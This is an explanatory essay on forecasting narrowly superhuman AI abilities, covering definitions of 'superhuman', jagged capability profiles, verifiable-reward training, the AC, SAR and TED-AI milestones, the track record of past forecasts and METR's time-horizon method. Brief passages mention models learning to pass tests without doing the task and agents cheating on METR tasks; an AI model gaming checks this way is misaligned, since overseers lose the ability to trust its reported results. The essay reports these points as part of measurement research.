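# Narrowly superhuman AI: when it arrives, whether it spreads to other domains, and how far AI improves itself

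## What is a narrowly superhuman AI ability?

An AI system has a narrowly superhuman ability when it outperforms the best human experts in one bounded domain without matching that performance elsewhere. In May 1997, Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with custom chess chips, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It could only play chess. Almost two decades later, AlphaGo, a system from the AI company DeepMind, beat leading professionals at the board game Go, and it could only play Go. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are harder to classify. The same model writes software, proves theorems and drafts letters, and it may outperform every expert at one of these tasks while making mistakes at another that a careful beginner would avoid.

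Forecasters try to estimate when such abilities will arrive and what could follow. AI research is itself a bounded domain, so a company whose models surpassed every human at it could use them to build models that surpass humans at medicine, law or physics. A superhuman skill might also spread more directly, if practice in one field made a model better at others. The terms need to be defined first, because people who disagree about dates are often talking about different events.

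### Better than whom, and at what price?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, points out that "superhuman" leaves open which tasks and which humans it refers to. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) had tried to settle both by classifying systems by performance and generality. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) The paper measures performance by the share of skilled adults that a system beats: half for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "exceptional" and everyone for "superhuman". Only people who have the skill count, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people literate in English. For generality, the paper distinguishes narrow systems, which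 handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Even game-playing systems get different ratings on this grid. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue and AlphaGo "exceptional", one level below the later game programs AlphaZero and Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the same scale but rates AlphaGo superhuman at Go and less than competent at everything else. Morris and colleagues probably chose the lower rating because Deep Blue and AlphaGo each lost a game in their most famous victories, and a system can win a match against a champion without being out of reach for every human.

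The choice of which humans to compare AI with matters more than such borderline cases suggest. In a 2026 analysis, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, used a statistical method that places AI models on a common ability scale and included groups of people as if each were another model. The groups scored as follows on technical and scientific benchmarks.

| Human reference group | Estimated ability | When the strongest models reached it |
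|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | almost reached at the time of the analysis |
| Top performer | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 (95% interval: May 2027 to March 2028) |

About five years separate the first row from the last, on the same tests and with the same models. The individual dates are less reliable than that gap. Most groups have only two to four scores, the last date comes from extending a straight line, and the "domain experts" were mostly people with or pursuing a doctorate who answered closed questions under a time limit. The lab warns that a model at expert level on these tests cannot necessarily replace an expert at work.

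Textbooks, software and better education make people more capable, so the human standard rises over time, as Genewein and colleagues observe. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, the DeepMind group fix the technology available to the humans. Their superintelligence must beat hypothetical teams of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the tools of 2010. They also consider a different test, which a system passes once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the result. A system may meet these standards for a narrow skill at very different times. For example, a model may beat every unaided mathematician long before mathematicians stop adding anything to what the model does alone.

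Whether an AI counts as superhuman also depends on its speed, cost and reliability. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used to forecast a "superhuman coder". To qualify, an AI had to be as productive as an AI company with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. This definition is as much about quantity as skill, and the group has since adopted a milestone with a weaker efficiency requirement. On reliability, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time at certain programming jobs that take a skilled person years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs little invention. For a 90% success rate, it predicts jobs that take a person hours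 or days. A claim that such a system is superhuman therefore needs to include the success rate.

Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median respondent expected unaided machines to outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but expected all human occupations to become fully automatable only by 2116. The two descriptions sound similar, and some of the 69-year gap must reflect how little thought the respondents had given to either, but it is still a good reason to check a forecast's definition before considering its date.

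### From single-game machines to jagged models

Deep Blue was narrow because its builders made it only to play chess. A language model is trained on text about almost everything, but it has weaknesses scattered among its strengths. Researchers call this pattern jagged. The term comes partly from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The experimenters described a "jagged technological frontier". *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines the pattern as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs, and traces the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the practical problem is that the failures are local and opaque, so a model can be very good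 on average while its user can't easily tell where it fails.

People have gaps in their abilities too, but their skills come in a more predictable order. Someone who can solve a doctoral problem in chemistry can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about where objects are in a room. Language models routinely solve problems that people find hard and fail at ones that people find easy. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense and visual puzzles, and when it put them back, the average human scored above the domain experts. This happened because the method measures difficulty by what AI finds hard, and the researchers who built the puzzles had mostly tested ordinary people on them, while the experts had taken the science exams. A single scale of ability becomes less reliable when the test-takers differ this much, and so does any simple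 claim that AI has "passed" humans.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed at a chess endgame task. According to the paper, the agent had superhuman programming skills, and it had already loaded chess libraries that could check whether its proposed positions were valid. After repeated failures it could have written that check, but it continued with the same bad strategy. It lacked the habit of noticing that an approach has failed and trying another, rather than chess knowledge or coding skill. One example from early 2026 is little evidence of how common such lapses are in newer models, but it shows that a system can have a superhuman skill and fail to use it where it would help.

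The profile of abilities also changes over time. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding, but no better than a somewhat capable beginner at some other tasks, including mathematics. Mathematics has since become one of AI's strongest fields. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent results includes a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. A two-way split into narrow and general describes systems like these poorly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this objection in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead, the highest being a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

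Some researchers doubt that breadth is the right goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other humans, since any decent program beats him. The researchers think that evolution tuned people for survival, that people cannot see their own blind spots, and that AI developers would get more from systems that quickly learn particular valuable tasks and then exceed humans at them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied to this kind of argument that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of any of these. They have a point about the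 word "general", which in most AI forecasts means "about as broad as a person". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) explicitly takes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. That meaning is enough for asking whether a skill spreads from one field of human work to another.

### Why mathematics and code come first

Much of the jaggedness comes from how developers train these models. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. This gives it broad knowledge and a command of many styles, but the text it learns to predict is text that people have already written.

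The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate worked examples, such as questions with good answers. SFT works for any subject in which someone can supply the examples. But it is only as good as those examples, and examples of superhuman work are hard to get when no human can do the work.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes that limit for some subjects. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt as right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Nobody has to know the solution beforehand, as long as the check can identify a correct one. In *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025), Sebastian Raschka explains that "verifiable" means a deterministic procedure can label answers as correct or incorrect. He gives mathematics and code as the typical cases, though developers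 can extend the idea to other domains. Tests can check a program, and proof-checking software can check a proof written in a formal language.

By contrast, a business strategy or a diplomatic letter is hard to score. The outcome may take years to appear, competent judges will disagree about it, and people can't review each of a million attempts. The training signal is therefore plentiful in some fields and scarce in others, and models improve most where it is plentiful. Karpathy's end-of-year essay *2025 LLM Year in Review* described models as "spiking" in ability in the vicinity of verifiable domains. It matters a great deal how far beyond those domains the gains extend, since a skill that rises only where results can be checked would leave most human work untouched.

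The same explanation applies to board games. The rules of Go determine the winner easily and without dispute, which is why AlphaZero could reach superhuman strength by playing against itself. Mathematics and programming allow similar checks on a far wider range of problems, but the checks are imperfect. Tests can miss a bug, and a model may learn to pass the tests without doing the task.

### Three milestones: AC, SAR and TED-AI

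AI research is part programming and part judgement, and it is only partly verifiable. Researchers can easily measure whether training code runs faster, but they may need months to find out whether an experiment was worth running. The AI Futures Project built its milestones around this difference, and many other forecasters now use those milestones.

The Automated Coder (AC) covers only programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says informally that an AC arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) applies the same test to the leading company. Under the group's formal definition from December 2025, the AI must work alone, use no more than 5% of the company's computing power, and get as much coding done as the company's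 human programmers would without any AI. Many fast, cheap and merely good copies could meet this definition, so an AC is superhuman in that it can replace a workforce, but it may not be a better programmer than the best human.

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from their results. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place the SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. To pass the formal test, a system must qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the company's computing power, match the taste of a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher.

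Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make this testable, the 2025 version of the definition sets a threshold based on remote-work jobs in the United States, which exclude jobs such as plumbing and surgery. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, the AI must be able to automate 95% of these remote-work jobs. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them at once using half of the country's AI computing power.

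AC and SAR are narrow milestones, and TED-AI is a general one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the same distinction when he describes an SAR as an AI that can "narrowly take over AI research". An AI could be mediocre at contract law and still qualify as an SAR. The definition leaves open whether anyone could build a system so good at research and so ordinary at other tasks.

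### Two routes from narrow to broad

Transfer occurs when training or skill in one domain causes a gain in another. If transfer is strong, a model that becomes superhuman at programming also becomes a better lawyer, without any extra training in law. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggested to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that models might do most of their learning on games, code and other simulated settings where data is easy to collect, then apply what they learn in settings where it is not. Narayanan thought that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations, which would limit the speed of the whole process. A new model that is better at both code and law is not necessarily evidence of transfer, because developers train their models on many subjects at once and it may simply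 have had more practice at both.

The other route is AI research, which doesn't require skill to transfer from coding to law. An SAR that knew little law could still work out how to train a model that knows a lot, by designing the exercises, finding a way to grade them and improving the learning algorithm. Genewein and colleagues list such recursive improvement as one of four possible pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger scale, new technical paradigms and large collectives of AI systems. AI speeds up AI research, the research yields more capable or cheaper AI, and that AI speeds up the research again. Mowshowitz expects the step from SAR to TED-AI to be quick for this reason. His inference holds only if the obstacle to a good legal model is a lack of research effort rather than, say, a shortage of computing power or of cases with known outcomes.

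To test for transfer, researchers train a model in one domain and test it in another. To assess the research route, they need to know how much of a laboratory's work AI already does and whether that has sped up progress. Both routes matter for the step from AC to SAR. Research taste is not as easy to check as coding, so a company that hopes to get from AC to SAR needs either some transfer from coding to taste or a way to train taste directly.

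## How well have past forecasts of superhuman abilities held up?

Many of the dates that people forecast for superhuman abilities have now passed. One of the best early records of these forecasts is a survey from May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 machine-learning researchers, 21% of those contacted. They estimated when each of 32 narrow tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each task went to a random subset of at least 24 respondents.

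### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

In February 2023, Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks and counted one as done only if somebody had publicly shown an AI doing it. He judged that 10 had been done, compared with about 9 expected from the researchers' probabilities. He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

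Someone who knew only that about a third of the tasks would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. The writer Scott Alexander was therefore generous when he joked, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, that nobody had predicted the AI revolution apart from the 352 experts in the survey. The researchers were right about the overall pace, but much less so about which tasks would come first, as this selection from Levermore's list shows.

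| Task | Median years to even odds, from 2016 | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Beat the best players on new Angry Birds levels | 4 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 5 | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 | No |
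| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 10 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 10 | Yes |

Eight of the 32 tasks had been given at least even odds of being achieved by the time of Levermore's assessment. Four had been achieved, and the other four were three video game tasks and a laundry task. The tasks achieved earlier than forecast mostly involved language, speech or code. Some of the game forecasts may have failed for lack of effort, since a superhuman Angry Birds player would make little money. Such cases are hard to grade because the forecasts were about when tasks would be "feasible", and a laboratory could have been able to build such a player but chosen not to.

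The wording of the questions mattered too. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, and their median answer was ten years. Others estimated the probability that it would happen within ten years, and their median answer was 27.5%. Levermore graded only answers to the first version of the question.

AlphaGo had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, so the survey by Grace and colleagues asked when a machine would do something harder, which was to beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and that Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The median answer was 17.6 years. The better-known forecast about Go came from Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs. In 2014 he told Wired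 that a machine might need another ten years to beat a professional without a handicap, but AlphaGo did it the following year.

### Mathematics came decades early

The 2016 respondents expected AI to need 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for university students, and 43 years to routinely and autonomously prove theorems worthy of top journals. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues put similar questions to 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey whose dates for human-level AI depended so heavily on the wording. Those respondents expected AI to need only 22 years to prove publishable theorems. They gave 27 years, or until about 2050, for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans".

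Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk, made a nearer-term forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI built before the contest had to win gold under time limits in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability of this below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano thought a gold would be significant evidence that powerful AI would arrive sooner, enough to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

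Shortly before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, no AI had reached gold-medal level, though Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, and that the contest's own coordinators had graded the solutions. OpenAI reached the same level without officially entering, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Christiano conceded after these results.

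The bet is weaker evidence about the two men than its fame suggests. Both thought a gold unlikely, and Christiano had agreed in advance that if he lost, he would at most double the weight he gave Yudkowsky's views relative to his own. An online prediction market on the same question did better than either of them. One trader reported in early 2022 that he had bet its price down from 58% to 40%, which he considered a bargain. Christiano had also given a 4% chance for the hardest problem, and that forecast held up for the period he named. The gold-level models of 2025 all failed problem 6, usually the hardest, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 contest.

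AI then improved quickly at research mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Assessments made only a few months earlier were soon out of date. In June 2026 the best AI solved six of ten unpublished problems in a test called First Proof, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), published in Nature, reported that AI still fell short of top mathematicians.

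On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's developers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

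This proof does not strictly meet the wording of the 2023 survey, because Alpöge guided the approach, though he told Mowshowitz's newsletter that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But for the median forecast of 2050 to be right, every problem of this kind would have to need human guidance for another 24 years, which is hard to believe. The 22-year forecast for publishable theorems also looks too long, though it has not strictly been met either. By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not yet explain the results well enough to write the papers alone.

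### Forecasts over a single year

Forecasters do much better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades predictions that 421 people made about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them read one AI newsletter or followed its publisher. Half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the average researcher did.

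| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (before Tier 4) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
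| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive because a new OpenAI model had raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. The revenue forecast missed partly because its starting figure was several months old. Even from an up-to-date base of $6.4 billion, though, the growth rates that many forecasters assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

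Other experts' forecasts were less accurate on code. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The benchmark's questions change over time, so later scores could be lower.

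Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters, had a similar experience. She works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, partly by their time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled human) at which a model succeeds half the time. On January 14, 2026, the longest measured horizon for software tasks was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she chose 24 as her median, with an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The February measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Her revised forecast also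 drew on examples outside the test, such as agents that had written a working compiler.

Cotra had made ten other forecasts in January, and in August she checked them with a lot of help from two AI models. In each of five areas, she had named one task she thought 80% likely by the end of the year and a harder one she thought 20% likely. AI had already beaten Pokémon games and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably produced a passable visual novel. It had come nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. The number of tasks achieved by August is less surprising, since her own probabilities implied that about five of the ten would happen by December. She also warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which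 tend to be easier for AI.

### AI 2027 was too fast

By contrast, *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, predicted extremely rapid progress. In February 2026, two of its authors graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They scored each numerical prediction by how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning it had kept pace and 0.5 meaning it had moved half as fast. They then grouped the predictions into categories and combined those into an overall pace of between 58% and 66% of the scenario's, depending on the method, which they summarised as roughly 65%. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75% on a preliminary analysis.

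The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in the February data, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse indicator. Individual results varied even more. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. METR's coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace the authors had intended to predict, but only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, but such predictions are easier to read charitably, especially when the authors are grading themselves.

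### AI as a forecaster

Forecasting is itself a skill at which AI might surpass people, and some people have predicted when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

Cowen looks right so far. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second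 quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, so the result is better evidence of a tie than of superhuman forecasting.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result from its own test, ForecastBench. Its report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that on some questions the test gives entrants the current price from a prediction market, and that no entrant, human or AI, has reliably beaten that price. A model could therefore match superforecasters on those questions mostly by copying the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work, but the sample is small and the company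 sells human forecasts. At least one sceptic has nevertheless changed his view. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that language models could not compete with the best forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he has also begun working with an AI forecasting company.

### Which errors recur?

Forecasters may tend to predict dates that are too late for tasks with an automatic check and too early for other tasks. RLVR, which depends on such checks, is a plausible reason, and few people in 2016 foresaw how well it would work for language models. Mathematics and cybersecurity fit the pattern as tasks where forecasts were too late, and laundry and radiology as tasks where they were too early. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. An August 2026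 Ars Technica article, cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that radiologists' work had changed but they still had their jobs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare AI researchers' forecasts for 18 tasks across their surveys and find that 15 had later dates in the recent surveys than in 2016. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants also became later.

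But there are too many exceptions for this to be a rule. StarCraft, Atari and Angry Birds all have automatic scores, and researchers expected AI to master them sooner than it did. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests, and both *AI 2027* and the 421 forecasters predicted higher scores than AI achieved. AI also gave good answers to open-ended questions earlier than expected, although such answers are hard to check. Commercial effort probably explains some of this, because companies had more reason to build chatbots than to build AI that plays Angry Birds. The radiology forecast was also about an occupation, which can survive long after AI masters one of its tasks. A forecaster's general outlook matters too. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast on many of the same kinds of measure on which more cautious experts were too slow.

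The famous cases also give a distorted picture, because people remember surprises such as Go and the Olympiad, while few remember that the median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right. Complete lists, such as Levermore's 32 tasks, are better evidence, but even they are biased when the forecast dates are distant. By 2026, the only error that can have shown up in a forecast for 2050 is that it was too late. This applies to the mathematics questions, which had some of the longest forecasts in the 2016 survey. The size of their error is still striking, but it doesn't show that long forecasts are usually too long.

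Hindsight can also make a surprise look predictable. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, written after the 2025 Olympiad, started from OpenAI's model o3, which could do 20-minute software tasks 80% of the time. It assumed nine months of progress, including six for the lag between internal and public models. If the task length doubled every three months, it would grow from 20 minutes to 160, more than the 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. One reader objected that "was predictable" suggests adjustments after the fact. The usual doubling time was four months, and the writer had shortened it for mathematics after seeing the result.

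## How are the arrival dates of such abilities forecast?

The simplest way to forecast a milestone is to ask people who know the field. Surveys of AI researchers gather hundreds or thousands of answers, but the forecast dates depend on how the question is worded. Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, so participants have a reason to revise their estimates as the evidence changes. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from two such sites, Metaculus and Manifold, that gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the 2047 median from the 2023 survey of academics, but the two groups answered different questions two years apart, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

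Rewards for accuracy work best when the answer comes soon. Someone who bets on 2040 has to wait 14 years for the result, and until then nobody can tell which forecasters are good at such questions. Forecasters who want to justify a distant date therefore usually extrapolate from something they can measure.

For decades, forecasters mostly based these dates on computing power. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and predicted when computers would match it. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system like the brain. She also estimated how far improved algorithms would reduce that amount, and counted the reduction as extra computing power. Forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute. Her median arrival date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution was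 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson added the effect of AI automating part of AI research. Its median date for AGI was originally 2040, but more recent data on computing and algorithms move it to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project considers the record of this approach surprisingly good. Since 2001, Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, which no longer looks extreme. But Moravec first forecast it in 1988 for 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. The weak point is the comparison with the brain, because nobody knows whether an AI needs as much computing as a brain, far more or far less.

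### Timing people and testing models

METR's time horizon measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Each task is scored automatically.

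The researchers then timed people with relevant skills, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that suits times differing by multiples. The people timed have about five years of experience but don't know the project in advance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

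Next, an AI agent makes six separate attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it got a high score by cheating. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the agent's success rate as a function of the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the probability is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and about 35% of ten-hour tasks.

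The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The horizon also applies to the kinds of task METR tests, and horizons in other fields can be much longer or shorter.

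### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it follows the formula

T(t) = T₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

where T₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀, and d is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025, with signs of a speed-up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, shortened the estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

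In METR's latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

If a model had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and a milestone requires 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 28 months, until mid-2028. At seven months, it takes just over four years, until spring 2030. The table adds a lower and a higher requirement.

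| Required horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 13.6 | autumn 2030 | early 2034 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time of seven months instead of four makes it 75% longer. The required horizon has a weaker effect. Making it ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year at four months each. The starting horizon hardly matters if the growth rate is right. If the horizon is 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches the required 2,000 hours in May 2028.

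Still, forecasters do not agree on the horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and this uncertainty can move the forecast date by years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether an AC would need a horizon of 100 years. Kwa and colleagues avoided the problem by forecasting only when the horizon would pass one month, which they put between late 2028 and early 2031.

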